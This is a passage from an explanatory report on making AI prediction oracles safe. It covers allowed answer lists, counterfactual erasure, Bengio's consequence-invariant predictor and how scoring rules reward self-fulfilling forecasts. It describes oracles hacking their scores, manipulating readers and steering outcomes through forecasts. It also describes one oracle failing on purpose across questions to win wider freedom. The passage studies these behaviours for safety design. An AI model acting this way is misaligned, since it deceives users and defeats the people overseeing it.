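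The low-bandwidth design also requires the trained oracle to care only about the current episode. The counterfactual design requires this too, and it also requires the oracle to be indifferent to its readers. If either assumption is false, the counterfactual design has no list of permitted answers to limit what the oracle can say.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A team led by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has tried to remove the motive to manipulate by changing how the predictor is trained. Chatbots learn to please the people who read their answers, and according to *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, this trains them to "care" about the consequences of what they write. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for a predictor that never gets such training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*,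 but they have not built one that meets them.

Their Scientist AI predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Each record is either a fact, such as a measurement or the output of a program, or a note that somebody said something. A record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim in 2025 can be true even though the claim is false, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This separation is meant to keep the predictor from picking up the aims of the people whose writing is in the dataset. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the data.

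The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on results. Less obviously, it also rules out saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose published forecasts come true most often. In the 26-company example, that would favour a version that predicted 10.5 over one that predicted 6. The designers may still record what happened after a forecast and add it to the dataset for a later training run.

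Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement formally. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. A training rule that preferred one future to an equally likely one would fail, because swapping the labels would reverse its choice.

In an illustration by Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor announces a chance of an upward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance, so the predictor could steer the number through its choice of forecasts. Swapping up and down is an allowed relabelling. A predictor that respects this symmetry cannot drive the number towards 10 from every starting point, because an upward push at −5 requires an equal downward push at 5. Bengio and colleagues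 acknowledge that it can still drive the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries are available.

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Scientist AI predictor can describe the world in which people read its answers. It treats publishing a forecast as an event whose effects it can predict, so an investor could ask what the company will earn if the published forecast is 6, and get the answer 7.8. This largely addresses Heitzig's complaint that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. A separate program chooses which forecast to publish by following written rules, including rules for breaking ties.

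### A bound made of two quantities

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no aims of its own. Real training stops short of that, and some of the imperfect predictors it might produce could be dangerous. To count as dangerous, a predictor must raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering, even though a filter holds back any answer that the predictor itself rates as too risky. It has to underestimate the harm to get past the filter. Bengio and colleagues prove that

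P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both quantities depend on sorting all possible predictors into bands by their distance from the target, so that those in one band are about equally accurate. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

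The bands are needed because training finds accurate predictors, which are extremely rare among random ones. Comparing only predictors of similar accuracy removes this effect and leaves the relevant question of whether training favours the dangerous ones among them. Given C_bad, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is also at most that.

The argument that R_shell is small depends on the harm requiring many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as the filter for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence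 would be a poor assumption, since a single mistaken belief, such as that growing reliance on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors.

They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariance leaves no training signal that points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The bound depends heavily on C_bad being small. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous, a C_bad of a billion would make the bound equal to 1, and therefore uninformative.

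Nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that the claims can at least be refuted. Researchers could train many predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little. For now, the theorem is more useful for showing what must be true for the design to be safe than as evidence that it is safe.

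The theorem has other limits. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result, and that the exact posterior would be safe behind the filter. They measure danger by the posterior's estimates, so they do not count hazards that the data do not reveal. They leave out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, hostile queries, agents built around the predictor, and interacting predictors.

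### A short list for an oracle without a motive

The two approaches are compatible. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as resting on affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. They aim to limit the first two while pursuing intelligence. An allowed list limits affordances, and erasure limits goal-directedness. The Scientist AI predictor already combines them to some degree, because its basic answer is a single probability of fixed precision, although the system around it can also return a written explanation.

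Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a reward that suits a counterfactual oracle with a short list of possible answers. The oracle names one outcome, x, and gives its probability, o. After an erasure, the scorer sets F to 1 if x happened and 0 if not, and gives the oracle a reward of S(F,o). Whichever outcome the oracle names, it maximizes its expected score by stating the true probability. That expected score is g(o), which increases with o, so the oracle names the most likely outcome.

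With the four earlier share-price ranges, whose probabilities are 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, and g(o) = o², the expected scores are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04. The oracle therefore names the £100 to £120 range and says 40%. With the shortcut −(F − o)², it would name the least likely range instead, because naming the 10% range has an expected score of −0.09 and naming the 40% range has −0.24. The shortcut drops the F² term on the grounds that the oracle can't affect F, but here the oracle chooses which event F refers to.

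Four ranges and 101 whole percentages make 404 possible answers, or about 8.7 bits, and a person could check them all. If the designers mistakenly include a dangerous answer, the oracle has no reason to prefer it. If the oracle does have a motive, perhaps because its goals extend to later episodes or it is cooperating with other oracles, it can still choose from only 404 answers.

The combination also has the drawbacks of both designs. The city with five bridges could use it, since a bridge's name and a percentage fit easily on a list, and the city wants to know what would happen if no one read the answer. But the oracle is rewarded only in years when its answer is erased, and in those years the city gets no warning.

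## How much influence fits in a short answer

An allowed list gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the oracle wants. If the oracle can affect the world only by choosing an answer from L, it has only |L| courses of events to choose from, one for each answer. Write H(o) for the expected harm once people have read answer o. Then

expected harm ≤ the largest H(o) on L.

If an oracle has to pick its answer from a list, even a malicious one can do no worse than pick the most harmful answer on the list, instead of writing the most harmful message it can.

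People can also examine every possible answer before the oracle sees the question. In the most extreme version that Armstrong and O'Rourke consider, the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released.

But escape is only one kind of harm, and people can read every answer on a list without knowing what each one would cause. Suppose a government asks whether a neighbouring country will attack within a year. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with "yes" as an answer. If it led the government to mobilise its army, and the neighbour mobilised in response, the answer could start the war it forecast. The oracle may predict this when the reviewers do not, since people consult it because it predicts events better than they can. The guarantee limits the harm to that of the worst allowed answer, but the designers have to guess how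 bad that answer is.

The length of the list L limits how much the oracle can raise the risk of a disaster by choosing its answer. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be one in a million if someone drew an answer from L at random. That chance is an average over the answers in L, so no single answer can have a chance of more than |L| in a million. With five answers, the chance is at most five in a million, even if the oracle deliberately picks the worst. With a million answers, one could make the disaster certain while the others were harmless. Each extra bit doubles the number of answers and therefore doubles this limit.

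### Counting the possible answers

Small changes in format can make a list much longer. Suppose a user divides the possible prices of a share into five ranges:

| What the oracle may report | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five ranges | 5 | 2.3 |
| A probability for each range, in steps of 10 percentage points | 1,001 | 10.0 |
| A probability for each range, in whole percentages | 4,598,126 | 22.1 |

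The last figure is the number of ways to split 100 percentage points into five groups. A row of 100 points and the four dividers that separate the groups has 104 places, and there are 4,598,126 ways to choose the four that hold the dividers.

Reviewers who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 83 hours for the 1,001 forecasts and almost 44 years, without a break, for the 4.6 million. They could save time by assuming that similar forecasts have similar effects, but this is sometimes false. In the earlier epidemic example, the authorities imposed distancing as soon as the forecast passed 50%, so two nearly identical forecasts could have very different effects.

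Coarse steps make the oracle's answers only slightly less accurate, and few decisions depend on the difference. If the oracle rounds a single yes-or-no probability to the nearest 10%, it moves its report by at most five percentage points, which raises its expected squared error by at most 0.0025.

The count also has to include everything else people could notice about a reply. If the oracle may decline to answer, a yes-or-no question has three possible answers, counting silence, which is 1.6 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal definition of a suitable question includes a blank answer on L, the list of possible answers, so reviewers can consider silence along with the rest.

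The timing of a short answer can carry much more information than the answer itself. An oracle that may say "yes" or "no" in any second of the next minute has 120 possible replies, or 6.9 bits, of which 5.9 come from the delay. One remedy is to have the oracle write its answer into a memory register of fixed size. The designers then destroy everything else in the box and read the register at a time they set beforehand. Until then, they also have to block physical leaks, such as radio signals or changes in the machine's power use.

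Some useful answers, such as mathematical proofs, may run to thousands of characters, far more than any cautious limit on length would allow. A proposal posted on LessWrong would let the oracle give such an answer while limiting its freedom to choose between answers. The designers start with a prior, a fixed probability distribution over all strings of text that favours short ones. They restrict it to valid answers, such as correct proofs of a particular theorem. The oracle then writes a program that produces valid answers at random. It must prove, to a simple program that people trust, that no answer will come up more than c times as often as it would under the restricted prior. People run the oracle's program once and read the output.

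Suppose a theorem has a million valid proofs, all equally likely under the prior, and one of them contains a dangerous message. With c = 8, no proof, including the dangerous one, can have more than an eight in a million chance of being chosen. The oracle has to spread its choice over at least 125,000 proofs, which leaves it 3 bits of freedom, compared with about 20 if it could pick any proof. Each doubling of c adds a bit. At c = 1, the program must match the prior exactly, and the oracle can choose only whether to answer. An ordinary allowed list is the special case in which all the answers are equally likely under the prior and c equals |L|.

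The proposal depends on random valid answers being harmless, and its author doubted that they always are. For example, if the question asks for a program that predicts some sequence well, careful people might be able to write a safe one even though a randomly chosen valid program would be dangerous. The oracle also has to understand the whole set of valid answers, which is much harder than finding one. If it fails, its users will be tempted to raise c and try again. An oracle that cooperates with itself from one question to the next could fail on purpose until its users had given it all the freedom it wanted.

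### Eleven permitted numbers

In 2019 Armstrong simulated several kinds of oracle on the same task. On each turn the oracle announced a prediction x between −5 and 5, and an outcome y followed that depended partly on x. The oracle tried to minimise its loss, (x − y)². The average outcome after a prediction of x was

- f(x) = 2x + 2 if x is −1 or less,
- f(x) = x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is 1 or more.

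Outcomes varied around this average, f(x), with a standard deviation g(x), which was 0 for predictions up to −2.5, 1 for predictions between −2.5 and 1, and x for predictions above 1. The expected loss is therefore (x − f(x))² + g(x)². An oracle can reduce the first term by predicting the average outcome correctly, and the second by choosing a prediction that makes the outcome less variable.

Armstrong added one rigged answer. A prediction of 2.5 had no loss at all, to represent an answer that hacks the scoring or tricks a person. The formulas give these values:

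| Prediction | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 2 | 6.78 |
| 2.5 | rigged | rigged | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

There are two self-consistent answers, −2 and 4, but the outcome is much harder to predict after an announcement of 4.

The low-bandwidth oracle had only 11 possible answers, the whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tried them all during the first 1,000 turns, then used the one with the lowest average loss for the remaining 9,000. Armstrong ran the program 1,000 times, and the oracle settled on −2 in 50.3% of the runs and on −3 in the other 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1, so the choice between them depended on chance results in the first 1,000 turns.

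A high-bandwidth oracle used the same method with 101 allowed values, in steps of 0.1. It found the rigged answer and gave it on every turn after the trial period.

Armstrong also tested what he called a deluded oracle, which took no account of its own effect on the outcome. It began with a random prediction and then predicted the average of all outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, where the loss is 16, and in the other 30.7% it got stuck at −5, where the loss is 9. In both cases its loss was higher at the end than early on. Its predictions pushed the outcome to values it predicted badly, even though it never tried to influence anything.

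The last oracle was counterfactual. Each turn had a 10% chance of an erasure, which replaced the announced prediction with 0, and the oracle learned only from those turns. It soon settled on 1, the average outcome after an announcement of 0. Predicting 2.5, the rigged answer, gave it no advantage because an erased prediction can't influence the outcome. As in the 26-company experiment, its prediction was wrong when there was no erasure, because announcing 1 led to an average outcome of 2.

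In the first two experiments, whether the oracle could cheat depended on whether 2.5 was on its list of allowed answers, not on the list's length. The list of 11 answers (3.5 bits) was safe because it contained only whole numbers, while the list of 101 (6.7 bits) included 2.5. If Armstrong had allowed steps of one half, the shorter list would have had 21 values (4.4 bits), including 2.5. A list containing only 2 and 2.5 would have let the oracle cheat with a single bit. If 2.5 had been removed from the list of 101, the oracle would have had no way to cheat with the remaining 100 answers and would have chosen −2.5.

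The length of the list still matters if designers do not know which answer is rigged. If they picked 11 of the 101 values at random, they would include 2.5 about 11% of the time. A shorter list lowers that risk in proportion, but it does not protect against a dangerous answer that is already on it.

Limiting the oracle to a list of whole numbers also did not stop it from steering the outcome. Suppose the number were a country's growth rate next year. If the oracle announced 4%, growth would average 4% but vary so much that the oracle would expect to score badly. It would expect a better score from announcing −2%, after which the economy would shrink by 2% on average, or −3%, after which it would shrink by exactly 4%. All 11 forecasts look equally harmless to a reviewer who does not know how the economy would react to each one.

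### One bit and two options

Economists have calculated how far someone can sway a rational person just by controlling what information that person receives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no further information she acquits everybody. If an investigation revealed who was guilty, she would convict 30%.

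The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that has two possible results, which gives the judge one bit about each defendant. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees this result, the defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

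This depends on a strong assumption about commitment. The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before he knows what it will find, the judge has to know how it works, and the law has to make the prosecutor report the result truthfully. If the prosecutor could say "guilty" whatever he had found, a judge who understood this would ignore him and acquit everyone. An oracle's users, unlike the judge, cannot see the rule it uses to pick its answers.

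Kamenica and Gentzkow show that commitment can only help the sender, so the prosecutor's gain in their model is the most he could get from any kind of communication with a judge who understands his incentives. The limit does not hold for a judge who mistakenly trusts him, since she would convict all 100 defendants if he called them all guilty. People who rely on an oracle because it has nearly always been right could be misled in the same way.

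Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender never needs more than one message for each action the receiver might take. He can achieve as much by recommending an action as by sending a more detailed report. The judge has two options, so the prosecutor needs only one bit, and a longer report would not get him more than 60 convictions. A yes-or-no answer can therefore influence a yes-or-no decision as much as any amount of evidence.

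The model leaves out flattery, threats and wearing people down until they agree, since none of these would work on a perfectly rational judge. They might well work on real users, but an oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot use them.

A short list of possible messages restricts a sender more when the reader has many options. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) considers a retailer recommending one of n products to a customer who cannot tell them apart beforehand. With only k possible messages, the retailer can still get at least k/n of what it would get with n messages, and in some cases it can get no more. With 10 messages for 1,000 products, it might get as little as 1% of what it would get with 1,000 messages.

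The first few messages can matter most. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) prove that giving a sender with k messages one more raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current value, with the worst possible payoff counted as zero. A third message could therefore at most triple the payoff, and an eleventh could raise it by at most 22%. Once there are as many messages as actions the receiver can take, further messages add nothing.

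Aybas and Turkel also solve some cases exactly, including one that fits a broker and a client. In this version, which uses invented numbers, one of ten companies is about to do very well, and each is equally likely to be the one. The client will buy shares in a company only if it is at least 50% likely to be the winner. The broker knows which company it is but earns the same commission whatever the client buys. The client knows what rule the broker follows.

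| Messages the broker can send | Bits | Chance that the client buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 100% |

With two messages, "buy A" and "don't buy", the broker says "buy A" whenever A is the winner, which is 10% of the time. The broker also says it in another 10% of all cases, when A is not the winner. The advice is right half the time, so the client takes it. With five messages, each naming a different company, the broker never has to say "don't buy". The broker names the winner when it is one of those five, which is half the time, and otherwise picks one of the five names at random. Every tip is still right half the time, so the client always buys.

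Those five messages carry no more bits than a choice among five price ranges. With ten messages, the broker could name the real winner every time but would earn no more by doing so. Shortening the list from ten names to five therefore makes the client miss half of the good investments without reducing the broker's earnings.

An oracle whose only goal was a high accuracy score would not follow the broker's rule, because doing so would make half of its answers wrong. The example applies to an oracle that has developed another goal, which is when the designers would most need the list to protect them.

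### What a published percentage does to voters

Election forecasts are the closest everyday equivalent of a low-bandwidth oracle's answers. A forecaster publishes one number, the chance that a candidate will win, and millions of people read it before deciding whether to vote.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, and others saw the chance of winning that followed from the same polls. For a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote, the chance of winning was 87%. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. The forecaster could change what readers believed about the race by choosing which of two accurate numbers to publish.

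In a second experiment, 1,171 people played an election game for money. Each began with $15 and could pay $1 to vote, which raised their team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it did not. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast with randomly chosen numbers. Voting fell by 3.4% when the stated chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points away. The forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect.

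Other researchers disputed what this meant for real elections, and the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver had objected that people in the first experiment were underconfident when they saw a probability. His objection has some merit, since those who saw 87% put the candidate's chance of winning at only about 70%. But they also expected far too large a margin, and a voter who expects a landslide may well stay at home.

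The psychologist Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make beliefs about the result more extreme. But four of their studies, with 854 people in all, found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood's team replied that about 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote, which left little room for an effect, and that the effect appeared when voting cost money. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's samples were too small to settle the question and said he did not know whether such forecasts could change the result of an election.

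Field experiments give more reason for doubt. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) sent real voters polls that showed either a close race or a lopsided one. The voters changed their beliefs about how close the race was, but they were no more or less likely to vote. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between how close people thought the race was and whether they voted. Gerber and colleagues add that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

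A single number reliably changes what people expect, but it is much less clear that it changes what they do. An oracle might have more effect than the forecasts in these experiments, which were assigned at random, because it could choose the answer that would have the largest effect on a particular occasion. In a close election, it would not need to influence many people.

### Taking away the conversation

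A low-bandwidth oracle can't argue for its answers. Recent experiments with chatbots give some idea of how much influence this removes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 19 language models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Some people read a 200-word message by a model, while others talked with one, typically for about nine minutes. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. The paper's figures imply that the message moved opinions by about seven points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about ten.

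The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

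Restricting the model to a list of allowed answers removes nearly all of this influence. A model that can only name one of five price ranges makes one factual claim, which the scorer will later check. It cannot respond to a user's doubts or overwhelm the user with 22 claims that nobody has time to verify.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that bandwidth itself matters. The study compared AI systems with expert human persuaders who had chosen their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was more persuasive, even after the experts had trained with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have said at important moments. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and keep its messages to human length, the coached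 experts were as persuasive as the AI. The AI's advantage had come from giving people more information faster. Without those limits, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment that separates the effect of an AI's arguments from the effect of prominence. People chose a book to buy, and would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time by chance. They picked one 22.4% of the time when sponsored books appeared among ordinary search results, 26.8% when they appeared among a chatbot's suggestions, and 61.1% when the chatbot actively tried to sell them. Most of the influence came from what the chatbot said about the books, which an allowed list would remove.

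These results are good evidence that free text makes an AI much more persuasive, but weaker evidence that an oracle without free text would be harmless. The people in the experiments had no particular reason to trust the AI, so it had to win them over by argument. But users of an oracle that had named the best stock ten years in a row would buy its eleventh pick without any argument, and the more accurate the oracle was, the more they would be willing to stake on its next answer.

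On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a live estimate of each party's chance of winning the House of Representatives. At about 8:15 p.m., a fault in the way it handled partial vote counts raised the Republicans' chance to 60%. Westwood and colleagues recount that the odds on the betting market PredictIt then moved above 50% for the Republicans, and yields on US government bonds rose briefly by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts thought the bond traders had reacted to the forecast, since little else was happening at that hour. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method, and the Republicans lost the House.

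## Whether a proper scoring rule keeps the forecast honest

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. An oracle's forecasts can affect the outcome because readers react to them, so its designers need to know which forecast earns the best score after those reactions. Oesterheld and colleagues work this out for an oracle that always gives the forecast with the highest expected score and knows its reaction function f, which describes how the outcome depends on the forecast. The people who set the scoring rule do not know f.

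### Accuracy and predictability

Write p for the probability that the oracle announces and q for the true probability once people have heard it, so that q = f(p). Under the squared-error score, the expected score is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

expected score = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises unpredictability, ranging from −0.25 when the event has a 50% chance to 0 when it is certain or impossible. A weather forecaster can change only the first term, but an oracle whose readers respond to its forecasts can change both, so it may score highest by accepting some inaccuracy in exchange for a more predictable outcome.

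Every strictly proper rule creates this temptation. In the general recipe, an honest forecast of p has an expected score of g(p). The graph of g has to curve upward, so some honest forecasts score higher than others, and the highest expected score is at 0% or 100%. If every honest forecast had the same expected score, g would be flat, all its tangent lines would coincide, and the oracle could announce anything without lowering its expected score.

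Suppose shareholders are about to vote on a merger, and the only self-consistent forecast is a 60% chance of approval. Some shareholders like to back the winner, so each extra percentage point in the announced probability raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. The reaction function is then f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6), which simplifies to 0.45 + 0.25p.

| Announced | True | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
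|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.0056 | 0.2444 | −0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | −0.23875 |
| 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.0056 | 0.2344 | −0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | −0.25 |

Substituting q = 0.45 + 0.25p into the expected score gives −0.45 + 0.65p − 0.5p². Its slope is 0.65 − p, so the score is highest at p = 0.65. The oracle therefore announces 65%, and the true chance becomes 61.25%.

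That error is small, but it grows quickly as the self-consistent answer moves away from 50%. If the self-consistent answer is 80% and the slope is still 0.25, then f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p and the expected score is −0.6 + 0.95p − 0.5p². The score is highest when the report is 95%, which makes the true chance 83.75%. Shareholders hear that the merger has a 5% chance of failing when the true chance is about 16%.

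Small differences between scoring rules also matter when the forecast can affect the outcome. The score 2pF − p² differs from the squared-error score only by F², which is 1 if the merger goes through and 0 if it fails, so this oracle can influence that term through its forecast. If the self-consistent answer is 60%, the oracle maximizes its expected score under 2pF − p² by reporting 90%, although the merger then has only a 67.5% chance of going through.

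### Influence, stake and curvature

The same calculation works for any smooth rule and reaction. The expected score is g(p) + (f(p) − p)g′(p), and its slope is

(f(p) − p)g″(p) + f′(p)g′(p).

Unless the best report is 0 or 1, this slope must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g′(p) / g″(p).

The left side is the amount by which the oracle misreports. On the right, f′(p) is its influence, the rate at which the true probability changes with the announced one. The next factor, g′(p), is the oracle's stake in the event, which is its score if the event happens minus its score if it does not. An oracle that has announced 60% scores −0.16 if the merger goes through and −0.36 if it fails, so it has a stake of 0.2 in the merger going through. The last factor, g″(p), is the curvature of the rule, which determines how heavily it penalizes inaccuracy.

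For the squared-error score, g(p) = p² − p, so the stake is 2p − 1 and the curvature is 2. At a report of 0.65, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.3/2 = 0.0375, which is the gap between 65% and 61.25%.

The formula also shows why the oracle does not stay at 60%. Raising the report from 60% to 61% raises the true chance by a quarter of a percentage point. This adds about 0.0005 to the oracle's score because the outcome is more predictable, and subtracts about 0.00006 because the report is inaccurate. Near the honest answer, the loss grows with the square of the misreport, but the gain is proportional to the misreport itself, so a small enough misreport in the right direction always raises the score.

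An honest answer can score best only if the oracle has no influence on the outcome at that point or no stake in it. The navigation app from the country-road example has no stake at its self-consistent answer of 50%, because the squared-error score there is the same whether or not the road jams. It therefore does best by announcing 50%. If the road jammed more easily, so that f(p) = 0.96 − 0.6p, the self-consistent answer would be 60%. The app would then do best by announcing about 57%, which would draw more drivers onto the road and raise the chance of a jam to about 62%. The merger oracle makes a likely event more likely by overstating its probability, and the app would do the same by understating it.

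Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the chance that a self-consistent answer between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring one is zero. They also prove that for any strictly proper rule and any answer strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function under which that answer is the only self-consistent one but another report scores better.

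The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true. Some other forecast must then score higher than the chosen one, because g is not flat. The proof then makes readers slightly less responsive, so that only the chosen forecast still comes exactly true. The higher-scoring forecast becomes slightly wrong, but it still scores higher if the change is small enough.

When readers respond strongly to a forecast, an oracle can score better with an inaccurate answer than with a self-consistent answer of 50%. If each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.9 points (a slope of 0.9), announcing 100% produces a true chance of 95% and an expected score of −0.05, compared with −0.25 for announcing 50%.

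### How large the error can be

Misreporting that is almost universal could still be trivial, so its size matters more than its frequency. If the slope of f always stays between −L and L, the formula implies that the misreport is at most L times the largest value of |g′|/g″. For the squared-error score, that ratio never exceeds one half, so with L = 0.25 the oracle's report can be wrong by at most 12.5 percentage points. For the logarithmic score, it never exceeds about 0.22, which gives a limit of about 5.6 points. In the merger with a self-consistent answer of 80%, a logarithmic score would lead the oracle to announce about 87% when the true chance is about 82%, which is less than half the error under squared error.

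The logarithmic score also prevents the oracle from claiming false certainty, because it gives an infinitely bad score to a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong. The squared-error score does not prevent this. If the slope in the 60% merger example rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the best report under squared error is 100%, even though the true chance is 80%.

A report can also be nearly accurate but far from the self-consistent answer. In one of the paper's examples, the true chance rises with the forecast at a slope of 0.97 for forecasts below 80%, and 80% is the only self-consistent answer. If the oracle announces 0%, the true chance drops to 2.4%. Its expected score under squared error is −0.024, compared with −0.16 for announcing 80%, so it announces 0%. Anyone checking the forecast against events would find it excellent, although the oracle has nearly eliminated an outcome that would otherwise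 have been likely. When the slope is at most L, and L is below 1, the report's distance from the self-consistent answer is at most the limit on misreporting divided by 1 − L. This limit is useful when readers respond weakly but uninformative when L is close to 1.

In simulations with two outcomes and linear reactions to the forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for slopes up to 0.5, some self-consistent answer produced an error as large as their limit on misreporting. They then simulated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes, and 948 of the simulations finished. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the announced and true probabilities. The average error was 0.10, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. Adding seven percentage points to one outcome's probability and subtracting seven from another's gives an error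 of about 0.10.

Errors above 5–10% were therefore common, but most of the random reactions were strong, so announcing one outcome as certain could produce quite different probabilities from announcing another. The simulations show how far an oracle with that much influence would misreport, but they did not measure the influence of real forecasts, which the voting experiments suggest is often small.

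### Two outcomes and three

A designer who can choose the rule can make the misreport much smaller, at least for yes-or-no questions, by making the curvature large compared with the stake for every possible report. An exponential rule does this. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′ = Kg and g″ = K²g, so the ratio of stake to curvature, g′/g″, is 1/K everywhere and the misreport is at most L/K.

With a slope of 0.25 and K = 25, the limit is one percentage point. In the first merger, the best report falls from 65% to 61.3%, and the true chance is 60.3%. In the second, the best report falls from 95% to 81.3%, and the true chance is 80.3%. The designer can bring the report as close to the true chance as they want by raising K.

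But the designer has to know a limit on the slope. If readers respond four times as strongly as expected, the possible error is four times as large. The slope has no limit for the authorities who impose social distancing as soon as a forecast passes 50%, so no choice of K would help.

The larger problem is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 25, misreporting by a given amount lowers the expected score about 65 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 485 million times as much at 90% as at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. They expect that an AI trained this way might predict much worse where the stakes are low.

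There is some evidence that the choice of rule affects what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training the same language model with five proper rules, using the same data and amount of training each time. All five rules reward the same honest answer, but the resulting forecasters differed. The model trained on the squared-error score did best on that score. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the best calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities matched observed frequencies most closely. None of the five was an exponential rule, which would weight probabilities far more unevenly.

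To keep the misreport below ε when the slope may be as large as L, a scoring rule needs curvature of at least roughly L/ε times the stake at every probability. Curvature is the rate at which the stake changes, so the stake has to grow in proportion to its own size, which makes it grow exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that are uneven in this way, even among moderate probabilities, and that the unevenness increases exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

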